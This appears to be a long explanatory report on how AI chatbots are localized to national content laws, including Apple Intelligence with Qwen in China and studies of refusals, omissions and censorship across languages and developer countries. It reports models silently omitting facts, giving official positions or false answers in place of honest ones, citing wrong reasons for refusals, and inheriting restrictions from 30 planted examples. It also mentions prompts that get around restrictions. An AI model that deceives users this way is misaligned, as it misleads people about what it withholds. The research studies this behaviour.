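The model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, because it chooses its words partly at random. If an instruction works 99% of the time and 10,000 people ask about the Lantern Party, about 100 of them will get the forbidden description. As Albergotti notes, users can also write prompts that get around a model's restrictions, or switch to open models that they run themselves. Training the model to avoid the topic would make the forbidden description appear less often, but it brings the side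 effects described above. Unlike removing a web page, which leaves other pages unchanged, training a model to avoid the Lantern Party may change how it writes about other parties.

### Finding out where the user is

Every method of localization depends on knowing the user's country. The developer can choose from several signals, each with its own errors. The table uses the earlier assumption that the law of the user's current location applies.

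| Signal | What it shows | Who gets the wrong country |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the internet connection seems to be | Travelers whose phones still connect through their home carrier; people on a company network or a virtual private network (VPN) that connects through another country |
| Account region | The country set in the user's account | Travelers; migrants who haven't changed the setting |
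| Place of purchase | Where a shop sold the device | Tourists who bought it abroad; migrants who brought it with them |
| Device settings | Language, time zone and regional format | Migrants who keep their first language; travelers who keep their home settings |
| Payment details | The country of the card or bank | Migrants with an old bank account; relatives who share a card across borders |
| Stated residence | What the user has told the company | Travelers; anyone who has moved since or gave a false answer |

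Network addresses identify countries well but more precise locations poorly. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four location databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, each pairing a network address with a known location. The databases gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time. The typical error was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, because carriers spread one block of addresses over a wide area.

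The country errors were also concentrated in a few places. For example, two databases located 167 satellite connections in the United States when they were in Fiji. To get reliable locations, Nabi and colleagues left out addresses that appeared in more than one place, which were probably shared addresses and VPNs. The error rate is therefore likely to be higher for a chatbot's users.

An error of 200 km matters a great deal when the jurisdiction is a US state such as Mississippi, which is less than 300 km wide. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked all network addresses in Mississippi because of a state law on age verification. Bluesky said the checks would take infrastructure and staff time that could overwhelm a small company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky's Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*. It later let adults back in if they proved their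 age with a photo ID or a credit card, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Treating one jurisdiction differently can therefore take resources for checking users as well as for changing the product.

Companies can combine signals to reduce errors. To install alternative app stores on an iPhone in Brazil, a user must have a Brazilian account and be physically in Brazil, according to Apple's *About alternative app distribution*. The phone checks this itself and sends Apple only the result, so Apple doesn't collect the user's location. Android Authority reported in 2024 that Apple had added a 30-day grace period before travelers from the EU lose some of these features.

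While Apple's AI features were unavailable in mainland China, access depended partly on where the device was bought. On a device bought elsewhere, Apple turned the features off only if the user was in mainland China and had an account there. A device bought in mainland China didn't have them in any country. A 9to5Mac reader who bought an iPhone while visiting mainland China still couldn't use them after leaving.

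How a company combines its location signals determines which users it places in the wrong country. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1 million users in the country that bans descriptions of the Lantern Party and 50 million elsewhere. The network address misses 2% of users in the country and wrongly places 0.1% of users elsewhere inside it. For the account region, these error rates are 10% and 1%. Assume for now that the two signals fail independently.

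| Who gets the restricted version | People in the country who escape it | People elsewhere who get it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a network address in the country | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Anyone with an account in the country | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Only people with both | 118,000 | 500 |
| Anyone with either | 2,000 | 549,500 |

When the network address is the only signal, about one in twenty of the people who get the restricted version are outside the country. The signal is wrong about only one outsider in a thousand, but far more people live outside the country than in it. A developer that fears fines will prefer the last rule, which denies more than half a million people a lawful answer in order to stop another 18,000 from getting a forbidden one.

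The figure of 500 is too optimistic, because the two signals often fail together. For example, a citizen travelling abroad with a roaming phone may have both a home account and a home network address. The developer could show users which country it has assigned them and let them correct it, but people inside the country could then change it to escape the ban.

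## How does Apple's AI service work in China?

Apple plans to offer Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in its phones and computers, under the same name everywhere but with different models in mainland China. The service uses Apple's own models for everyday tasks and passes some requests to an outside chatbot. That chatbot has been ChatGPT in most countries, but in China it will be Qwen, a family of models from the technology company Alibaba. The Chinese version was still in testing in early December 2026, so the evidence about it consists of announcements, news reports and short trials of a test version.

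### What the Chinese rules require

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The rules apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

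Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from generating content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans content that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. The ban on damaging the country's image is much broader, since an accurate answer about the Tiananmen Square killings could violate it.

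Article 9 holds a provider responsible, as the producer, for the content its service generates. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, and report to the authorities. The Measures neither require nor expressly forbid telling the user that something is missing. An omission notice like OpenAI's might therefore be lawful in China, though a regulator could still object to one that named the banned subject.

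Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, a company must register a general chatbot before launching it. The 2024 technical document *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* describes how to prepare. The company compiles at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on a sample of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history.

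Because of this limit on refusals, a provider can't comply by having its model refuse everything. The model has to discuss Chinese politics acceptably, which is harder than refusing. Under the same document, companies that build on someone else's foundation model were to use a registered one. That would rule out ChatGPT as the outside chatbot, since OpenAI has not registered it in China.

### From the US launch to the Chinese beta

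Apple Intelligence first launched in the United States in October 2024, with the iOS 18.1 iPhone update. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed a partnership with Apple. According to *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026), he said that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and "in the end they chose to do business with us". Nine months later, Bloomberg's Apple reporter, Mark Gurman, still could not determine a launch date in China, according to 环球网's *古尔曼:Apple Intelligence 在中国市场的发布日期无法确定* (2025).

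Apple briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users in March 2026, months before it had permission, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*. At least some of the software was evidently ready by then, so the later part of the delay was probably due more to approval than to engineering.

The CAC completed the registration on July 8 and published it a week later. The technology site 快科技 reported in *国行苹果智能过审！集成阿里千问提供AI能力支持* (2026) that the applicant was Apple's subsidiary in Shanghai. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) that Apple Intelligence was one of seven on-device AI services for smartphones that the regulator registered that month. Others on the list came from Chinese phone makers, so local companies had to register such services too.

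Apple needed permits as well as registration to launch. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the industry ministry issued the permits in October, allowing Apple to put Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, another Alibaba model, on its iPhones. The government must also approve later updates to the models. A correction to a dangerous medical answer, for instance, might then reach Chinese users later than users elsewhere, unless officials handle such cases quickly.

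Apple announced the launch on October 31 and opened a test version to developers on November 4. A third test version followed on December 1, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). Apple had not yet released the service to the public on December 2, when MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reported that it would arrive with iOS 27.3 in December but gave no exact date.

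### What happens to a request

In China, Apple's own models summarize text and emails, rewrite and translate text, clean up photos and create custom emoji, according to *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026).

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can pass questions that need broader knowledge to Qwen. A user can also ask about a photo, a PDF or a presentation. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that, according to Apple, the phone will ask for the user's permission before it sends a question, document or image to Qwen. 爱范儿's *连夜实测 iPhone 国行 AI，亮点和槽点都在这了* (2026) describes a trial of the test version in which the reporter asked Siri for the price of a flight from Guangzhou to Shanghai. Siri showed Qwen's answer with a link to the Qwen app.

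Writing Tools, the feature that edits text in any app, uses Qwen only to create new material. The user selects "Compose with Qwen", describes what she wants, and receives text or an image. Visual Intelligence, which works through the camera, has three buttons. "Ask" sends the picture to Qwen, "Translate" translates any text in view, and "Search" looks for similar images. Searches go to Baidu, China's largest search company, by default, but a shopping app on the phone can also supply results.

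This is the only function that a trial has clearly linked to Baidu. A Baidu spokesperson confirmed in July that the company was working with Apple on the Chinese features but didn't describe Baidu's role (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*).

Outside China, the steps have been much the same since Apple added ChatGPT in December 2024.

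| Request | Mainland China (test version) | Other countries (from December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize or rewrite a text | Apple's models | Apple's models |
| Ask Siri a question it can't answer itself | Qwen, with permission | ChatGPT, with permission |
| Write a new text from a description | Qwen | ChatGPT |
| Ask about something in front of the camera | Qwen | ChatGPT |
| Find similar images | Baidu by default | Google |

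The table's two columns may be less alike than they look, because "Apple's models" are probably not the same in both. In August, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support (AsiaOne, *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, 2026). "Support" could mean anything from renting computers to Apple to supplying training data that teaches the model what to avoid. Only supplying such data would give Alibaba much influence over the model's answers.

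Reports also differ on how much of the service runs on Qwen. In July, 快科技 repeated Chinese media reports that Qwen would handle tasks too demanding for the phone. On the day of the October announcement, an academic quoted by Xinhua called Qwen the "primary system-level AI backbone". Constantin describes Qwen as an addition to features that run on Apple's models. Her account of the release is probably more accurate, because she was reporting on Apple's own announcement and her description fits the test version, where Qwen's functions carry its name.

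Privacy may also differ. Outside China, Apple sends heavier tasks for its own models to Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that not even Apple can read the data. MacDailyNews reports that requests in China go to local servers instead, but gives no source. 快科技 also expected all user data to stay on servers in China. Alibaba has promised not to train its models on requests made through Apple's service, but the promise doesn't cover how long Alibaba keeps those requests or when it must hand them to the authorities.

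The Chinese service lacks some features. The largest is Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant Apple showed in June 2026. Tolomia thought the July registration had removed the obstacle to Siri AI, but Apple left it out of the October announcement. Siri AI relies on Google's Gemini, another foreign model, which may be why. Image Playground, Apple's app for making pictures, is also absent. Users can still generate images with Qwen, so the rules evidently allow Apple to offer image generation through a local partner's model.

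### Which phones get the Chinese version

The launch covers the iPhone 15 Pro and most later models, provided the phone and Siri are set to English or Simplified Chinese. iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset need separate approvals. According to Xinhua, a phone qualifies if the owner bought it in China or if both its location and its Apple account are set to China.

Before the launch, Apple used almost the same test to decide who went without its AI features. It now uses the test to decide who gets the Chinese version. Someone in Shanghai using an iPhone imported from Japan will have Qwen if her account is Chinese, but presumably not if it is Japanese. A Canadian visitor using her own phone and account should keep her usual version, although ChatGPT may not work while she is in China.

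MacDailyNews reports that iPhones bought in China stay locked to the Chinese version of Apple's AI service abroad. A student who buys an iPhone in Shanghai and moves to Berlin would then get answers that meet Chinese content rules in a country where those rules don't apply. The Measures cover services to the public in mainland China, so their text doesn't require this. Apple may have chosen to set the version by place of purchase because that is hard to fake, or officials may have asked for it in private.

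### The filter reported in 2025

In February 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Alibaba was building a software layer for Apple's devices in China. The software would check the output of Apple's own models and change it to meet the Chinese government's demands.

Such a layer would matter more than the use of Qwen in one respect. A user who sends a question to Qwen has agreed to do so and knows that the answer comes from Qwen. But a filter on the phone could alter the summary of an email about a protest without sending any request off the device, so the permission prompt would never appear.

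Apple has confirmed the partnership and the points at which Qwen takes over. Reports of its October announcement mention no filter. MacDailyNews wrote in December that phones sold in China download "a local security mechanism for content filtering", but it names no source and may be repeating the older claim.

Trials of the test version have not confirmed the report so far. 爱范儿's reporter tried using it to soften a complaint to a boss, remove a bicycle from a photo and summarize a phone call about dinner. These tasks were unlikely to trigger a political filter, so the results provide very little evidence either way.

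Reuters' August report also suggests that Apple may have trained a model for China and built the restrictions into its parameters, which would make a separate layer less necessary. But companies can use both methods, and the registration test covers only the resulting answers.

A fairly simple way to learn more would be to put two iPhones in flight mode, one bought in Shanghai and one bought abroad, and ask both to summarize the same two passages, one about the Tiananmen protests and one about a protest in another country. Because the phones would be offline, any difference between their summaries would have to come from the phones themselves. If the Shanghai phone gave a stock error message for the Tiananmen passage only, that would point to a filter. A fluent summary that left out the killings would be harder to interpret, because either a specially trained model or a layer that rewrites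 text could produce it.

### Samsung and Tesla

Other foreign companies have made similar substitutions. When Samsung launched its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, it used Baidu's Ernie models in China for functions that relied on Google's models elsewhere. In August 2025, Tesla's Chinese terms of use listed two local models, ByteDance's Doubao for commands such as setting the temperature and DeepSeek for conversation. Tesla's American cars were getting Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

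Apple is unusual because it reportedly also trained its own Chinese model. According to *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China*, Apple could become the first foreign company allowed to operate its own proprietary model in the country.

### What a local partner changes

When Siri passes a question to Qwen, Alibaba's training and filters determine what the answer leaves out. Apple decides when Siri offers to pass on a question and how the phone displays the answer. Apple could add a warning that answers from Qwen follow Chinese content rules, but it can't restore a fact that Qwen omitted.

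Different published rules also apply when Apple's partner changes. OpenAI has promised to disclose when it omits information for legal reasons, but that promise doesn't bind Alibaba. If the Lantern Party's country adopted the same arrangement, a user who asked Siri about the party would see a request for permission and then the local model's answer. She would know which model had answered, but not necessarily whether anything was missing. A label naming the model is therefore a poor substitute for a notice that information was omitted, especially since Chinese models often avoid political subjects.

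Apple still bears legal risk when it uses Alibaba's model, because Apple's Shanghai subsidiary registered Apple Intelligence and the Measures hold the provider of a service responsible for its content. If Qwen produced a forbidden answer inside Siri, the regulator could question Alibaba about the model and Apple about the service that displayed it. How the two companies would divide a penalty presumably depends on their contract, which they have not published. A carmaker or phone maker that uses a partner's model without registering a service may be less directly responsible for the content, but it still chose to put that model in its product.

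The main advantage for Apple is probably that Chinese content rules affect only Qwen and whatever model Apple trained for China, so the models it uses elsewhere can stay as they are. Any side effects of training a model to avoid political subjects are also limited to the Chinese version. The disadvantage is that Chinese users get a different model even for questions that no law restricts. Apple limits this by using Qwen only for certain requests, although its own models in China may differ as well.

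Apple can still promise Chinese users the same buttons, the same request for permission and a choice about whether to use the outside chatbot, but not the same answers. In a June 2026 press release about the global service, Apple warned that some features might not be available in all regions or languages. That warning covers missing features, but not the possibility that a feature available everywhere under one name could give different accounts of the same event in different countries.

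### Objections in Washington

The New York Times reported in May 2025 that White House officials and members of the House committee on China had questioned Apple about the Alibaba deal, including what data Apple would share and what commitments it would make to Chinese regulators. The officials and lawmakers worried that the deal would help a Chinese company improve its AI, spread chatbots subject to Chinese censorship, and make Apple more dependent on Beijing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized Apple for not being open about the agreement. Apple's executives reportedly couldn't answer most of the committee's questions, and the company made no public reply at the time.

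The October announcement partly resolves the question about data, since users must approve what is sent to Qwen and Alibaba says it won't train on that data. The announcement doesn't cover what Apple has agreed with the regulator, including how officials review updates.

By July 2026 members of Congress were considering legislation to restrict American companies' reliance on Chinese AI, according to Tolomia. If such a law covered products sold in China, Apple could not use Qwen there, while Chinese rules would still keep it from using ChatGPT. Apple could obey both countries' laws by withdrawing its AI service, which China doesn't require it to offer. It might also drop only the outside chatbot and keep the functions that run on its own registered model. Whether American lawmakers would accept that could depend on what Alibaba's "support" in training the model involved.

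## How much do models' answers already differ by language and country of origin?

Apple deliberately gives its Chinese users a different service. But even a model offered everywhere under one specification, with no local variants, gives different users different answers. The language of the question, the user's location and the developer's home country can each affect the answer, and they usually change together. A student in Shanghai who asks Qwen a question in Chinese and a student in Boston who asks ChatGPT in English differ in all three respects, so comparing their answers can't show which of the three caused any difference.

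### The same question in another language

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, audited Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, around the 2024 elections. They wrote 50 questions about the European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election, translated them into nine more languages, and asked each one twice. They used Dutch network addresses wherever possible to keep the apparent location the same across languages.

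Copilot often replaced its answer with a stock message that it couldn't respond to the topic. It did this for 93% of the questions about the European election asked in English but only 23% of those asked in Greek. For the US election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German.

Microsoft had promised safeguards after an investigation showed that Copilot would write election propaganda, so Greek speakers got more answers but less protection. Nothing suggests that Microsoft intended this difference. The filter was probably better at detecting election questions in English, although Stanusch and colleagues couldn't rule out a deliberate choice. In Dutch, it blocked 45% of the questions about the US election but only 25% of the matching questions about the European election, in which Dutch citizens could vote.

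Three months later, the researchers repeated the 50 European questions by hand in four languages and discovered by chance that the English rate had fallen from 90% to 30% and the Polish rate from 80% to 28%. Copilot now treated the languages similarly, but only because it had become more permissive.

Language matters less on average than the Copilot figures suggest. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from the United States and half from China, on 768 requests in eight languages. Most of the requests asked for help gaining power or taking it from someone else. Averaged over the models, refusal rates differed by at most five percentage points between languages. Individual models varied more. The odds ratio between the languages a model refused most and least often was 1.5 to 2 times what chance would produce. But the models had little in common in which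 languages they refused more often, so a developer can't learn much about how language affects its own model from tests of someone else's.

### Rules that change without notice

The Copilot audit shows how quickly a measurement can go out of date, and OpenAI's models have shifted in a similar way. Refusals of text about Israel rose in August 2025, most steeply for pages on the country's global image, where GPT-4.1's refusal rate went from 20% to 60% in two weeks. GPT-5 showed no such rise, so two models from the same company treated the same text differently.

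Dai and colleagues checked the later rise in refusals about abortion by repeating some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused every request to repeat Wikipedia's "History of abortion" and never refused to repeat an unrelated page on skilled workers. The repeats matter because GPT-4.1 had refused 173 of about 3,100 pages on some occasions but not on others, so a small rise in one category could easily be chance.

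GPT-4.1's explanations for its refusals were also unreliable. It cited the length of the text in about 70% of them, including one for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times. A model that writes its own omission notices could also give the wrong reason in them.

### Models from different countries

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of them, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

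Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused to repeat about 31% of pages on subjects sensitive in China, whether the text was in English or Chinese. GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

These comparisons don't show whether Chinese models are cautious about politics in every country or only in China. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) answered this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by writing lawful, nonviolent political requests and changing only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English requests the models refused.

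| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from US developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with one in a Chinese city and pointed the user to official channels.

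The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to help organize people but only 33% of requests to help state an opinion. The gap was just as large when the user wanted to support the government. This resembles earlier findings that censors on Chinese social media remove calls to collective action more readily than criticism.

American models also refused more often when the setting was China. Liu and colleagues don't establish why, but the models may be treating organizing there as dangerous for the user.

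The evidence that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general is much weaker. In a separate test of harmful requests, such as for help rigging an election, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. With only eight models, a difference that large could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Martorell and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of the developer's country on whether models refuse to help people gain or take power.

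Models from different countries also differ in tone. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people. The developer's region and the language of the question both affected how favorable the descriptions were. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, so a model's country of origin is only a rough guide to the views it expresses.

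### What refusal counts miss

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured both refusals and silent omissions, which, unlike refusals, give the user no sign that something is missing. They asked 14 models, all from 2024, about 2,371 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, and collected 156,486 answers.

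Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but some models refused questions about people from their own country much more often. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and DeepSeek and Qwen did so when asked about people born in China. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many other models showed no such pattern.

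Language mattered too, though less predictably. The two Russian models refused most often in Russian, but DeepSeek, Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o in Chinese. Some of these refusals were harmless. In one, the model only explained that there are two well-known people called Michael Collins.

To measure omissions, Noels and colleagues used agreement among the models to decide what a complete answer would contain. If at least 80% of the models accused someone of a certain crime, for instance, they counted the accusation's absence from another model's answer as an omission. They applied the same method to praise, human rights and the UN's development goals.

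Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out information about them. Counting only refusals would have missed this. The evidence is thin, though, because the models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures in that test. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also relatively short, and most of the models used to set the standard were Western.

Omission can be hard to distinguish from evasion. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in refusals between requests about China and those about other countries was 42 points smaller in Chinese, partly because the models deflected some requests they had refused in English.

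A false answer can hide even more information. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

When DeepSeek's R1 avoids a question, it usually gives an official position instead of openly refusing. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 wouldn't answer properly, after removing any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock praise or official statements. For example, it answered a question about the origins of Taiwan's independence movement by stating that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

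This collection can't show how often R1 restricts its answers, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers it restricted. They therefore generated 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects drawn from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 restricted all 30 answers on 66 subjects. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialization.

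The researchers also translated the original 10,030 questions. R1 restricted 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Some decline was likely, because the set included only questions that had already triggered a restriction in English. But this selection can't explain why the rate fell by almost 40 points in Farsi and hardly at all in Chinese.

### Uneven data or deliberate policy?

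Many of these differences could come from uneven training data instead of anyone's policy. Years of censorship have left little about some subjects on the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it may have less information about them. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ahmed and Knockel that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese characters, which mainland China uses, but not when asked in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan. An American company seems unlikely to have written a rule that treats the two scripts differently.

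Governments can also influence the data more directly. A 2026 *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that state-controlled media appear in training data and can make models more favorable to the institutions and leaders those media promote. A model may therefore repeat a government's positions even though its developer never decided that it should.

But uneven data can't explain everything. Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions on less sensitive subjects, which the Chinese government allows people to discuss. If the Chinese models were merely less informed or more cautious, they should have refused these questions about as often as the more sensitive ones. They refused them far less often, and the gap in refusal rates with the American models narrowed.

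ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before China's rules on generative AI took effect, refused the least. This is only weak evidence that the rules increased refusals, because ChatGLM also has academic origins, which might explain its lower refusal rate.

Requests that differ only in place names provide stronger evidence. Chinese models helped with petitions and protests far more often in an invented town, whose politics they had no information about, than in Beijing or Shanghai. The models could also distinguish criticism from organizing. Three of them correctly classified about 95% of requests to criticize the government as involving no organizing, yet the Chinese models as a group refused 42% of such requests in English.

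The best evidence on R1 comes from comparing it with V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model and so from largely the same web text. V3 restricted 13% of the 10,030 questions, which were chosen because R1 restricted them. That selection exaggerates the gap between the models, but most of the gap probably comes from post-training. When R1 restricts an answer, it also skips the reasoning it normally writes first, and it is unlikely to have learned to do that from web pages.

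None of this proves that a particular law caused a particular refusal. A company that fears fines may train its model to avoid much more than the law forbids, and training against other harms can also make a model refuse political questions. A developer that wants uniform behavior needs to know the cause, because better data in a neglected language won't remove a restriction that someone trained into the model on purpose.

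### How content rules travel inside a model

A filter on a company's servers affects only the people who use those servers, while a restriction in the model's parameters is included in every copy of the model.

DeepSeek appears to use both a filter on its service and restrictions in the model itself. Its service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for some of Dai and colleagues' requests, which suggests a filter. But Naseh and colleagues also found the restrictions in the version of R1 that people can download and run themselves, and so did CrowdStrike when it asked for code for Falun Gong. V3's stock answers came through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so DeepSeek's own filter is unlikely to explain them.

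A foreign company that builds on such a model can therefore import China's content rules without knowing it, as Pan and Xu warn. Some American companies build on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was using Alibaba's Qwen.

How much this matters depends on the product. Few people will ask a home rental service about Tiananmen Square, but restrictions can also affect requests that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao. If an American travel app gave the same refusal, its users would have no reason to suspect that Chinese speech rules were involved.

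The restrictions don't always carry over when a developer uses one model to train another. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1, a process called distillation. These models gave restricted answers to at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions, perhaps because few of the examples concerned sensitive subjects.

However, a model can learn another model's restrictions from very few examples. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples plus up to 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave restricted answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more restrictive on other subjects sensitive in China. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little.

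A company that knows about the problem can correct much of it. The US search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 restricted subjects, and its version gave no restricted answers to the 10,030 questions. Perplexity needed a list of restricted subjects to do this, and a business that downloads a model to answer customers' questions about deliveries is unlikely to make one.

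### Does the user's location matter?

Studies that change the user's location while keeping the language the same are hard to find, even though developers usually rely on location when they localize a product. *PowerBench* comes fairly close. Martorell and colleagues kept the requests in English and put the user's country in the system message. In one version, for instance, an American user wanted to take power from someone in China, and in another the roles were reversed. Swapping the two sides changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.7 points.

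That small figure may understate the effect of each person's country, because the swap changed both countries at once. When the researchers separated the two effects, models refused more requests if the user was from China or one of its allies, and also if the other person was, so the effects partly cancel out in a swap.

Individual models can react much more strongly to a nationality. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that 58 of Llama 3.1's 60 responses to North Korean prompts were refusals, compared with 33 of 60 for American prompts, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found the largest drops in answer quality for people with little formal education who were also foreign or non-native speakers of English.

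Nationality is different from location, though, and telling a model where someone lives tests only the model. It can't reveal a filter or instruction that the company applies only to network addresses from a certain country. To detect those, researchers have to connect from that country or appear to.

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) describes a way to compare answers across countries while keeping the language set to English. Before the 2024 elections, automated browsers connected from five European countries and the United States, with their language set to English or the main local language. But they collected only 174 answers from language models, too few to reveal small differences between countries.

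In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), researchers gave a values survey to Chinese and American models, in Chinese and in English, and told the models to answer as a Chinese or an American person. They tested combinations of model origin, language and assigned nationality, so they could estimate the effect of each one separately.

A test of localization could do the same with real connections instead of assigned nationalities. Researchers could ask in two languages what the Lantern Party stands for, connecting from the country that forbids any answer and from the one that protects such answers, and using a model developed in each. Adding the same question about a party that no country has banned would make 16 combinations. Researchers should repeat each question many times, count refusals, and check the answers against a list of facts.

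If a model's answers changed with the country the user connected from, regardless of language, the company would probably be localizing by country. If they changed with the language in both countries, uneven training or filtering across languages would be more likely. A gap that appeared only for the banned party would suggest a specific rule rather than a generally weaker model.

The results could still be hard to interpret, because a model may treat the language as a clue to the country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), all seven models tended to do this when a legal question didn't name a place.

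## Can a model tell which country's law applies?

To follow local law, a model must first work out which country's law applies, and users often don't say. Someone who asks how unemployment insurance works may not name a country, and the language of her question is a poor clue if she has moved abroad. During the 2026 tax season, a Canadian business magazine described accountants correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. Wang and Suresh cite that report in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, their audit of which country's rules models describe when a question doesn't name one.

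The researchers wrote 60 short prompts on legal and administrative subjects, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", each in English and Chinese. They gave these to seven models, four from US developers and three from Chinese developers, under three conditions: with no system message, with one telling the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and with one telling it to give only its single best response. Neither system message mentioned a country. A bilingual annotator labeled all 2,520 answers according to the country whose rules each one mainly described.

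Wang and Suresh report the American and Chinese models separately. The table combines all seven.

| System message | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Comparison of countries | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
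| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| One answer only | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When not required to give a single answer, the models usually compared countries or spoke in general terms in English. In Chinese, they assumed China about half the time under every condition. Requiring a single answer roughly tripled the share of English answers that used US rules. A business that tells its chatbot to give one definite answer may therefore be describing US law to customers in Canada or India, even though its instructions never mention a country.

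All seven models leaned the same way under all three conditions, but by different amounts. With the three conditions combined, GPT-5.4 used US rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

It is reasonable to assume that someone writing in Chinese is asking about China if most of a service's users live there. That assumption is less reasonable for the American models, which applied Chinese rules to 43% of the Chinese-language prompts when they had no system message. OpenAI has not registered ChatGPT in mainland China, so many people who write to it in Chinese presumably live elsewhere.

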